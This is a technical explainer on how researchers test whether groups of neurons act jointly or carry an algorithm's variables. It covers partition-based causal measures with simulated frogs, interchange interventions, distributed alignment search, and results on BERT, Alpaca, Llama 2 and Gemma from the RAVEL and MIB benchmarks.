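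A group can pass this test without carrying a feature or having a code that is nonlinear in the way an exclusive-or is. Albantakis and colleagues prove that when a unit switches on because at least k of its inputs are on, every group of up to k active inputs has an irreducible effect on it. So when a unit that needs all ten of its inputs switches on, all 1,023 groups of those inputs have irreducible effects on it, even though a threshold on the sum of the inputs fully describes what the unit does.

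### Frogs with and without a predator detector

Grasso and Albantakis, with Jonathan Lang and Giulio Tononi, illustrate the test with simulated frogs in *Causal reductionism and causal structures* (2021). The frogs eat small bugs that appear on their left or right, but they must jump over a larger predator, the "super-bug", which is a left bug and a right bug joined.

An F3 frog has one central neuron for left bugs, one for right bugs and one for super-bugs. The super-bug neuron triggers both motor neurons, which makes the frog jump over the predator. An F2 frog has only the left-bug and right-bug neurons. A super-bug activates both, and together they trigger both motor neurons, so the frog behaves just like an F3 frog.

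An F1 frog has one central neuron and can detect bugs on only one side. Suppose a left F1 frog and a right F1 frog sit side by side in front of a super-bug. Each detects a small bug on its own side and jumps that way, so both escape. The same two kinds of neuron are active as in the F2 frog, but neither frog has detected a predator.

The partition test separates these cases. The super-bug neuron in the F3 frog counts as a mechanism by itself, and so does the pair of neurons in the F2 frog. The pair in the two F1 frogs has an α of zero.

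To see why, suppose that each motor neuron in the F2 frog fires with probability 0.8 when only the central neuron on its own side is on. When both central neurons are on, both motor neurons fire with probability 1. After a split that lets each central neuron affect only its own side, the calculation averages over the other neuron's state, so each motor neuron fires with probability 0.9 and both fire with probability 0.81. If every other split lowers this probability more, α is log₂(1/0.81), or 0.30 bits. In the two F1 frogs, each motor neuron depends on only one central neuron. With the same firing rate of 0.8, both motor neurons fire with probability 0.64 before and after the split, so α is zero.

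Whether the pair has a joint cause can depend on noise in its neurons. Grasso and Albantakis report that the cause of the active pair in the F2 frog is the sensor pattern produced by a super-bug, in which the outer two of three sensors are on and the middle one is off. The frog's neurons are noisy. Suppose each central neuron fired exactly when its own outer sensor was on and the middle sensor was off. The left neuron's firing would then determine the state of the left and middle sensors, and the right neuron's firing would determine the state of the right sensor. Splitting the pair would lose nothing, so α would be zero. By this measure, making the frog's detectors more accurate would remove the joint cause, although the frog would recognise super-bugs at least as well as before.

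### Copy, XNOR and AND

Grasso and Albantakis also compare three small networks in which two units, B and B′, feed into C and C′. In each network C′ copies B′, but the rule for C differs. All four units are on. For each network, they ask whether the pair C and C′ has a cause that neither unit has alone.

| Rule for C | Cause of C | Cause of C′ | Probability that B and B′ were on, given C and C′ | The same after the least damaging split | α of the pair's cause |
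|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy B | B | B′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B XNOR B′ | B and B′ | B′ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| B AND B′ | B and B′ | B′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the XNOR network, if C is on, then B and B′ were either both on or both off. If C′ is on, then B′ was on, but B could have been on or off. Only C and C′ together show that both inputs were on, so the pair has an irreducible cause. This is close to synergy, but the calculation uses interventions and concerns one particular state.

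In the AND network, if C is on, both inputs must have been on, so C′ adds nothing. In the copy network, each unit accounts for its own input, so the pair can be split without loss.

A group can pass the test for causes and fail it for effects, or the reverse. In the AND network, the pair C and C′ has no irreducible cause, but the pair B and B′ has an irreducible effect on C. Calling a group a mechanism is therefore incomplete without saying whether this refers to its cause, its effect or both.

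### Does a neuron-by-neuron account leave anything out?

Grasso and Albantakis use these examples to argue against causal reductionism, the view that there are no further causes to find once we know what caused each neuron to fire or not. They accept that knowing how every neuron works is enough to predict everything the system will do, but they argue that prediction is different from causation. A list with one cause per neuron includes the super-bug for the F3 frog but not for the F2 frog, though both detect it and escape. The list also does not distinguish the F2 frog from two F1 frogs, which have no predator detector.

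The best-known reductionist argument is that causes at the level of single neurons determine the state of every neuron, and these states determine the state of every group, so a separate cause for the group would be redundant. Grasso and Albantakis answer that the states of a group's members determine the group's state but do not cause it. The group could therefore still make a causal difference of its own, and splitting the group is meant to test whether it does.

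A reductionist can also reply that the frog example leaves out too much about the individual neurons. Each motor neuron responds to both central neurons in the F2 frog but to only one in the F1 frogs. The full input-output rule of each neuron includes this difference, so it can be described without mentioning groups. And α depends only on these rules, since Albantakis and colleagues calculate the probability of each next state by multiplying the probabilities of the separate units.

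This reply seems right. A complete description of the neurons leaves out nothing important, unlike a list of one cause for each neuron. The partition test can still be useful because it summarises which groups matter in a given state, which is hard to see from a list of rules.

But the summary depends on how "cause" is defined. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A set of variables is a cause if changing it, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values, would change the outcome, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. When both inputs and the unit are on, this definition gives a different result from the partition test for all three units.

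| Unit | Cause by Halpern's definition | Cause by the partition test |
|---|---|---|
| AND | A and B, separately | the pair |
| OR | the pair | A or B, undetermined |
| XNOR | A and B, separately | the pair |

Halpern's definition tests A with B held on, and an XNOR unit then depends entirely on A. The partition test averages over both states of B, and on average A makes no difference. Albantakis and colleagues defend averaging because it reflects how the unit works in general. No experiment could settle this disagreement, since both definitions start from the same facts about the unit.

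Researchers also disagree about the underlying measures. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, point out that no measure of integrated information is universally accepted and that different researchers have proposed different ones. Hoel is also one of the authors of *What caused what?*

A more general problem is that the order of an interaction depends on how one describes the system, as Pérez-Reche (2026) explains in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*. Adding a variable can simplify a joint interaction, and leaving one out can complicate it. Neuron C simplified the interaction in the exclusive-or code, and the F3 frog, which has one more neuron than the F2 frog, needs no high-order mechanism to detect super-bugs.

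The order of an interaction also depends on which states can occur. In one of Pérez-Reche's examples, three units can each be +1 or −1, but their sum is always 1. Two of them must then be +1 and the third −1, so their product is always −1. An interaction that depends on this product is therefore constant across the possible states, even though it appears to involve all three units. The partition test gives every combination of states equal weight. Albantakis and colleagues argue that how likely a state was should not affect what it caused. In a trained network, however, equal weighting means judging a mechanism partly by activation patterns that no input produces.

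### Applying the test to trained networks

Like the complexity measure of Ehrlich and colleagues, the partition test needs units with a limited number of separate states, so researchers would have to sort a network's activations into ranges. The result can depend on the ranges they choose. Grasso and Albantakis analysed a small system in which reducing each unit from three states to two raised the strength of a cause from 0.28 to 0.41 bits. They see such differences as a way to find the level of description at which causes are strongest. But for researchers who only want to know whether a group of neurons forms a mechanism, the choice of ranges is another decision that could change the answer.

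The test also requires the probability of every possible transition, including those from states that the network never enters. Twenty on-off units have about a million joint states. A group of ten units can be split into parts in 115,974 ways, before counting the ways to assign later units to each part. The published version of *What Caused What?* says that an exhaustive analysis is feasible only in rather small systems and expects larger ones to need approximations.

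The method was also designed for direct causes over a single step. According to the published version, some standard cases of preemption have no direct equivalent in such a model. Backup heads are cases of preemption, and their responses can pass through several layers, so the test does not yet cover one of the clearest examples of combined causes in language models.

Nobody appears to have applied the partition test to a trained network beyond toy size. The image classifier in *What caused what?* has three inputs and three hand-designed detectors. Mattsson and colleagues come closest to a trained network, but they use a different measure because searching through all the splits would take too long. They force the units of a layer into random states and measure how much information the whole layer passes to the next one. From this they subtract the information that each connection between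 two units carries separately:

φ = I(layer; next layer) − Σ I(unit i; unit j)

Their networks were very small. One classified irises from four measurements and had two hidden layers of five neurons. The other classified only the handwritten digits 0 to 4, in images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, and had two hidden layers of six. The digit network developed a higher φ during training than the iris network. Mattsson and colleagues conclude that the harder task requires more joint effects.

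In this measure, redundant information can cancel out joint effects, a flaw that Griffith and Koch also found in simple subtraction. The measure also describes the layer as a whole, so it doesn't identify which neurons act together or in which states.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* applies Halpern's definition to networks with ReLU layers and yes-or-no inputs. The causes it computes are sets of input variables, such as facts about the case given to the network, not groups of hidden neurons.

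A researcher who already has reason to suspect a particular group of neurons can avoid much of this work. Testing every on-off combination takes four runs per input for two neurons and 1,024 for ten, with the rest of the network running normally. These runs are enough to distinguish AND, OR and exclusive-or for those neurons on those inputs.

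## Matching an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons

Trying every on-off combination of a few neurons shows how they affect the output, but not what they stand for. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what they stand for. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, assigns each of its variables to some of the network's neurons, and checks whether changing those neurons affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for language models, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) set out a general theory.

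### Two causal models and an alignment

A causal model consists of variables, a list of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each, which is a rule that calculates its value from the values of other variables. An algorithm that adds three digits, x, y and z, could have these mechanisms:

S = x + y

output = S + z

An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. If an experimenter sets S to 9, the output is 9 + z whatever x and y are. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its neurons, and its mechanisms are the neurons' weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

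An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of neurons, with no neuron in more than one set, and it can leave some neurons out. It also includes a translation, τ, from the joint state of each set to a value of the variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that sets one or more whole sets of neurons,

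τ(network after i) = algorithm after τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) prove that every alignment amounts to ignoring some neurons, merging each remaining set into a single variable, and merging the states that mean the same thing. Suppose one neuron holds x, another holds y, and the alignment assigns both to S, the variable for their sum. The states (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (3, 0) then all translate to 3. Because the alignment treats the two neurons as a single variable, it contains no information about what each one contributes.

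### Swapping in a value from another input

Activations can take any value, so researchers can't test every intervention. An interchange intervention uses only activations that the network produces on some input. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but sets the chosen neurons to the values they take on a source input.

In the example of Geiger and colleagues, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally gives 6 for the base. With S taken from the source, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. A set of neurons passes this trial if replacing its values with those from the source makes the network answer 12 too. An answer of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and 15 would mean it had also transferred the source's z.

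The experimenter doesn't have to know beforehand which value of S each state of the neurons represents. For each input, the experimenter assigns the neurons' state the value that S has on that input. If the same state occurs on two inputs with different values of S, the alignment fails.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

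IIA = matching swaps / all swaps tested

For digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs. An exact abstraction has to match on all of them.

The five networks below all add correctly. Each has three hidden neurons, A, B and C, and C always equals z. The first and last networks come from the 2021 paper, and the other three are variations on them. Each cell gives the answer after the example swap, followed by the IIA over all million pairs.

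| A and B | Network's output | Swap A | Swap B | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = x + y | A + C | 12 (100%) | 6 (7%) | 12 (100%) |
| A = B = (x + y)/2 | A + B + C | 9 (7%) | 9 (7%) | 12 (100%) |
| A = x, B = y | A + B + C | 9 (10%) | 9 (10%) | 12 (100%) |
| A = B = x + y | the larger of A and B, plus C | 12 (53%) | 12 (53%) | 12 (100%) |
| A = x + y, B = x + y + z | B | 6 (7%) | 15 (10%) | 15 (10%) |

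In the first network, only A carries S to the output. B holds the same number, so a probe would read S from it perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on B. In the last network, the output doesn't depend on A or C, so no set of hidden neurons passes the test. That network adds x, y and z in a single step and doesn't use x + y, even though A holds it.

The fourth network shows why one successful swap is weak evidence. Swapping A alone gives 12 because the source's sum is larger than the base's. When the base and source are exchanged, the algorithm's answer is 3 + 6 = 9, but the network still takes the larger sum from B and gives 15.

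An irrelevant neuron would get an IIA of 7%, because base and source have the same x + y in 6.7% of pairs. On a task with two equally common answers, it would get about 50%. An accuracy of 60% could therefore be excellent on one task but little better than chance on another.

### The smallest set that passes

These tests can show whether a variable lies in one neuron or several. The researcher finds a set of neurons for which the swap succeeds on every pair of inputs, then tests every smaller part of that set. If the swap succeeds with a single neuron, that neuron carries the variable alone. If no smaller part works, the whole set is needed to carry the variable.

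Here is the procedure applied to the three codes for "plural", again assuming that later layers read each code correctly and that its four rows are equally common.

| Code | IIA for A | IIA for B | IIA for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The smallest matching set is neuron A in the dedicated code and both neurons in the other two codes. In the dedicated code, the irrelevant neuron B scores 50% alone, as does each neuron in the exclusive-or code. Adding B to A doesn't improve the score in the dedicated code, but it raises the score from 50% to 100% in the exclusive-or code.

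Removing neurons from a set one at a time can miss a smaller set that works. Suppose a network has neurons A = x + y, B = x, D = x and C = z, and its output is A + B − D + C. B and D cancel, so swapping A alone gives the right answer, 12, as does swapping A, B and D together. But dropping B from that set gives 9, dropping D gives 15, and dropping A gives 6. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that the variable needs all three neurons, although A alone is enough. A set of k neurons has 2ᵏ − 2 smaller non-empty subsets, and finding that one fails doesn't show whether the others would.

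The 2025 paper includes a hand-built network in which a variable is aligned with four neurons. It receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. Each shape is represented by two numbers. The variable "first pair matches" is aligned with four hidden neurons, which hold the positive and negative parts of the differences between the two shapes' numbers. All four are off when the shapes match, and two are on when they don't. Geiger and colleagues checked every swap for this variable, the same swaps for the second pair, and all 531,441 combinations in which the two variables come from separate sources, and every one succeeded.

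All four neurons are needed, because changing an unequal pair of shapes into an equal one means switching off whichever two neurons are on, and each of the four is on for some pair. The variable therefore lies in a joint state, though a simple one, since we can read it by checking whether the four activations sum to zero.

The procedure doesn't distinguish between kinds of joint state. It returns the pair for the exclusive-or code, for a sum split into halves and for two backup copies. It also returns the pair when A holds x and B holds y, although the hidden layer has not yet added them, because replacing both numbers also replaces their sum. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) accordingly treats a successful alignment as necessary for an interpretation, but not as a guarantee that the network implements the algorithm.

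### The frogs again

The partition test checks more directly whether neurons act together, and the simulated frogs show how its result can differ. In the F2 frog, two central neurons jointly control both motor neurons. In the pair of F1 frogs, each central neuron controls only its own frog's motor neuron. An algorithm could have one variable, "what is in front", whose value can be nothing, a left bug, a right bug or a super-bug. This variable alone would determine the movement.

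The table uses the same firing rates as before and adds the assumption that a motor neuron never fires when the central neuron on its own side is off. The base input is an empty scene, and the source input is a super-bug. Each cell gives the firing probabilities of the left and right motor neurons.

| Central neurons swapped | F2 frog | Two F1 frogs |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
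| Right only | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| None, but with the super-bug as input | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

In both systems, swapping both neurons reproduces the response to the super-bug but swapping either one alone does not, so the smallest sufficient set is the pair. Yet the partition test finds a joint effect of 0.30 bits for the F2 pair and none for the F1 pair.

The swap had to succeed because it replaced everything that the motor neurons respond to, so they could only behave as they do on the source input. Swapping any layer through which all the information passes must also succeed if the algorithm's output depends on a single variable. The addition example is a harder test because z must keep its value from the original input. Swapping the whole hidden layer replaces z too, so the network outputs 15 and the test fails. A successful swap shows where a variable is, but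 not whether the neurons there act jointly.

Interchange interventions can still reveal the difference if the researcher tests a second algorithm, with a separate variable for each side that controls only the motor neuron on that side. Two F1 frogs pass this test because swapping the right neuron's state never affects the left frog. The F2 frog fails because, when the left neuron is already on, switching on the right one raises the left motor neuron's firing probability from 0.8 to 1. The failure of this algorithm is therefore evidence that the neurons act jointly, while the success of an algorithm that merges them is not.

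The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. When both inputs of an OR unit are on, the partition test finds no joint effect, since either input is enough to keep the unit on. The smallest set of neurons that matches the variable "A or B" is still the pair, because some swaps have to turn the unit off, which requires changing both inputs. The results differ because the partition test applies to one state at a time, while the match to a variable has to hold across all states. When both inputs are off, the partition test would also find a joint effect.

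Unlike the partition test, swaps can span many layers and take each set's state from a real input. But they only test algorithms that someone has thought of, whereas the partition test requires no hypothesis about what the neurons mean.

### Searching a real network

A large layer has too many groups of neurons to test them all, and testing each group requires a swap for every pair of inputs. The 2021 study avoided most of this work by testing only whole vectors. The researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT was right on 88% of test examples. The researchers' algorithm first works out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related, then combines these relations into an answer.

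The researchers searched 11 layers for each of 14 intermediate variables, looking only at the vectors above a few relevant tokens. They drew 1,000 examples and swapped vectors between all one million ordered pairs. The 154 combinations of variable and layer took an average of 1.15 hours each, or about 177 hours in total.

The match was only partial, so Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between members succeeded. Within such a group, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. They also required at least one of the swaps to change the algorithm's answer, because a network can easily pass the test when a swap should change nothing. For almost every variable, they found a group containing a significant share of the examples. The groups were much smaller for an older type of network, which answered only 46% of test examples correctly.

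The best location for the relation between the two sentences' objects was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase. Probes could detect this relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. The researchers always swapped all 768 coordinates of a vector together, so the swaps don't show whether the relation lies in one coordinate or many.

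### When variables share neurons

Constructive abstraction assumes that different variables occupy separate sets of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even with two neurons. Their network computes p AND q, where each input is 0 or 1:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

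The output is true if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose H₁ represents p, the base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the output true. But H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, so their sum is only 1.54 and the output stays false.

This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so H₁ has an IIA of 94%. Swapping both neurons also replaces q and scores 75%, the same as a network that always output "false". No set of neurons represents p exactly, but the two neurons' activations are just p and q rotated by 20°, and rotating them back gives each variable its own coordinate. Distributed alignment search looks for such rotations.

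Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, distinguish concepts that lie along the neurons' axes, concepts that lie along other directions at right angles to each other, and concepts whose directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. Matching each concept to its own set of neurons works only in the first case. The second case requires a rotation first. In the third, an experimenter cannot set every concept independently.

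### Features that an experimenter can set separately

In Geiger and colleagues' simplest case of polysemantic neurons, a rotation gives each concept its own coordinate, as in the AND network. To cover other cases, they define modular features by how interventions on them combine rather than by their shape.

Modular features are variables that obey two rules after an invertible function, called an alignment map, has re-expressed the network's state. Interventions on different features must give the same result in either order, and when two interventions set the same feature, the second must completely override the first.

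A single number can contain several modular features. If a neuron has the value 47, one operation can set its tens digit to 9 and another can set its ones digit to 2. Applying both gives 92 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 3 afterwards erases the 9. The two digits are therefore separate features, although no rotation could separate them because one neuron has only one axis. Geiger and colleagues think that allowing features to be only directions would be too restrictive, and they cite the onion codes of recurrent networks, which may need a nonlinear map.

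Overlapping directions break the first rule if the experimenter sets each feature by moving along its direction. For example, two neighbouring directions in the toy network's pentagon overlap by 0.31. Starting from zero, setting feature 1 to 1 and then feature 2 to 0 leaves feature 1 at about 0.90. The opposite order leaves feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0.31. Features in superposition can therefore be meaningful without being modular in this sense.

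### Which changes of coordinates preserve a match

If researchers can re-express a network's state in different coordinates, they need to know which changes preserve an established match. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study variables aligned with blocks, which are separate groups of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks only if it makes an invertible change inside each block and then reorders the coordinates. The alignment must also be updated to match the new coordinates.

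Their counterexample turns a dedicated code into an exclusive-or code. Two variables each have a coordinate of their own, x₁ and x₂, with values of 0 or 1. The new coordinates are

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

y₂ = x₂

No information is lost, but reading the first variable now requires both coordinates, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. The intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy y₂ into y₁", which doesn't set either coordinate to a fixed value. The two descriptions still make the same predictions, but the variables are no longer stored in separate coordinates.

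A change that mixes blocks can preserve a particular match by coincidence. Suppose the variables are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄, and the change replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃. The added x₃ appears twice in the first variable and cancels, so both variables can still be read from their own blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between separately trained networks. They trained a small reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data with known factors, and four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. When they translated edits of a block from the reference autoencoder to these four, the outputs stayed close to the correct ones, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The theorem covers only exact matches with known blocks, and it doesn't provide a way to find the blocks.

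The result also limits what the smallest-set procedure can establish. Rotating a dedicated code inside its block can spread a variable from one coordinate over several, while the block still matches the variable equally well. The size of the smallest set is therefore a property of the network only where the network has a privileged basis, as in the MLP activations.

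## Searching for variables spread over many neurons

In the AND network above, a 20° rotation separated two variables spread over the same neurons. Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with thousands of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from the results of swaps.

### Learning a rotation

The researcher picks a variable of the algorithm, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors at that place for the base and source inputs. An orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or mirror a space but not stretch it, re-expresses both:

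z_b = R h_b

z_s = R h_s

The experimenter builds a new vector z′ from the first k coordinates of z_s and the remaining coordinates of z_b, then rotates it back:

h′ = Rᵀz′

The network computes the rest of its forward pass from h′. R is random at first, so the output rarely matches what the algorithm predicts for the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R over many pairs of inputs to make the predicted output more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed.

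Suppose two neurons hold two variables, a and b, in the form

h = (a + b, a − b)/√2

The base has a = 1 and b = 0, so its activations are (0.71, 0.71). The source has a = 0 and b = 1, so its activations are (0.71, −0.71). The aim is to copy only the source's value of a into the base.

| What the experimenter swaps | New activations | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
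| The rotated coordinate (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Swapping neuron 1 does nothing because it has the same value on both inputs. Swapping neuron 2 changes both variables. The rotated coordinate equals a, so swapping it changes a alone.

Gradient descent can find this coordinate because the result changes smoothly with the direction. A direction 30° from neuron 1's axis gives a = 0.32 and b = −0.18, and one at 45° gives the intended value of 0 for both. A search over single neurons can try only 0° and 90°.

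*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping neurons is the special case in which R leaves the coordinates unchanged. The best rotation therefore does at least as well on the training pairs as the best set of k neurons, although gradient descent may fail to find that rotation.

The number k counts dimensions, not neurons. In the example, k is 1, but the direction draws equally on both neurons. In a larger layer, a single direction could draw on thousands. To find out how many neurons carry a variable, researchers have to look at the direction's weights or run a separate search over neurons.

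DAS can also find a conjunction. Suppose later layers read the exclusive-or code for "plural" by computing C = ReLU(A + B − 1) and then A + B − 2C. Their output depends only on A + B, which is 1 for plurals and 0 or 2 for singulars, so swapping the value along this one direction always transfers the answer.

| Code | IIA for the better single neuron | IIA for one learned direction |
|---|---|---|
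| Dedicated | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted sum | 69% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 100% |

DAS succeeds on the exclusive-or code, where a linear probe fails, because the network's later layers decode the variable. If those layers instead computed the absolute value of A − B, the direction to swap would be A − B, and other decoding methods might require swapping the whole plane. But researchers can't tell from a successful one-dimensional swap whether the code is a weighted sum or a conjunction.

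### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on networks they had trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, the same task their hand-built network performs. Each trained network had three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons and solved the task perfectly. The algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches.

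In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, DAS reached 88% accuracy with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight, where the two subspaces fill the layer. The best groups of neurons reached 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of single neurons gave 73%. In the second and third layers no method did well, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations.

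The second test used BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the relation. The algorithm's variables are whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word entails the second. In BERT's ninth layer, DAS assigned each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions and matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, while the nearest neuron-aligned version matched it on 51%.

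To see what the subspaces contained, the researchers ran a second search inside each one. In the equality network, they looked for the first object's identity within the subspace for "first pair matches" and did no better than chance, so that subspace holds the relation without the objects. But in BERT, they could swap one word's identity separately within the entailment subspace with 97% to 98% accuracy. The layer was storing the two words, so the perfect score didn't mean that BERT had computed their relation by that point, just as a network can hold x and y without having added them.

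The comparison was also less fair to neurons than it looks, because the direct search tried only groups of adjacent neurons, even though the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) allowed any combination of the 48 hidden neurons. Across ten newly trained networks, on a version of the equality task with 100 fixed objects, their groups of neurons averaged 99.3%, compared with 99.7% for DAS. In the network they illustrate, the group for one variable had six neurons and the group for the other had five.

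Their method can change some neurons more strongly than others, so its interventions are not quite plain swaps. Still, the result suggests that much of the original gap came from a poor search. The equality variables lie in joint states of only a handful of neurons, which fits a layer whose ReLUs give it a privileged basis.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Ordinary DAS needs a separate training run for every value of k, and a vector in a 7-billion-parameter model can have 4,096 dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size something that training can adjust. Their version, Boundless DAS, mixes base and source values in each rotated coordinate i:

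z′_i = (1 − m_i) z_b,i + m_i z_s,i

For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate and ends at a learned boundary B, the weight is approximately

m_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − i)/β))

The number β controls how sharp the boundary is. If B is 200 and β is 10, coordinate 190 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 210 a weight of 0.27. Moving the boundary slightly therefore changes the output slightly, and gradient descent can use that change to adjust the boundary. The researchers gradually lower β during training. At β = 1 the same two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and in the final test the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

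Researchers studied Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. It had to say "yes" only if a price lay between two stated limits, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested whether Alpaca used any of four algorithms that would each solve the task.

| What the algorithm computes along the way | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
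| The midpoint between the limits | 70% |
| The pair of limits as a single interval | 72% |

With random rotations, the first two algorithms score about 50% and the last two about 60%. The evidence therefore favours separate checks of the limits by a wide margin. A rotation learned with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well with $2.51 and $5.51. Other rotations still worked when Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the start of the prompt and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, swaps still produced the algorithm's answer in up to 71% of cases, so Wu and colleagues think the model was using the same mechanism and narrowly getting the answer wrong.

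Successful subspaces used 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A yes-or-no variable could in principle be encoded along one direction, so these subspaces may hold more than the result of the comparison, as the entailment subspace in BERT did.

### RAVEL: changing one fact and leaving the others

Editing a subspace that encodes a city's country should change the country the model gives for that city without changing, say, its continent. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this requirement on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A typical trial runs Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" while replacing the supposed continent feature with its value for Tokyo. The answer should become "Asia", but under the same replacement the model should still output "French" as the language spoken in Paris.

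The cause score is the share of trials in which the targeted attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

score = (cause + isolation)/2

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
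| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Masked neurons, trained on both goals | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The masking method gives every neuron a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to use. Training pushes these weights towards 0 or 1 and penalises large sets of neurons. For the last two rows, training also includes trials where the answer should not change.

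An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, with nearly 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. By this standard, only the DAS scores are clearly good, and the SAE did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. The comparison was also uneven, because masking and DAS learned from the results of swaps, while a linear classifier picked the SAE entries that predicted the attribute. Masking and DAS had the same kind of training, so the gap of 4 to 8 points between them is better evidence that rotation helps.

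Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. All five methods that used labels had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues think such failures may be evidence of how the model stores knowledge, since it may not keep every pair of attributes apart. Separation improved with depth. For the country subspace, isolation rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

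### MIB: neurons, SAE features and learned subspaces

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, removed the unevenness by using the same trained mask to select neurons, principal components or SAE entries. DAS again learned its own directions.

Two of the tasks are multiple-choice tests, one on the colours of objects and the other, ARC, on school science. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source prompt, and the two prompts use different letters. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model give the base prompt's second letter, while copying the letter should make it give the letter of the source's right answer. The benchmark also includes the city attributes from RAVEL.

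The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B as percentages. The first number is the average IIA over layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE entries | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: position | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Colours: letter | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 63 (79) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
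| ARC: position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC: letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
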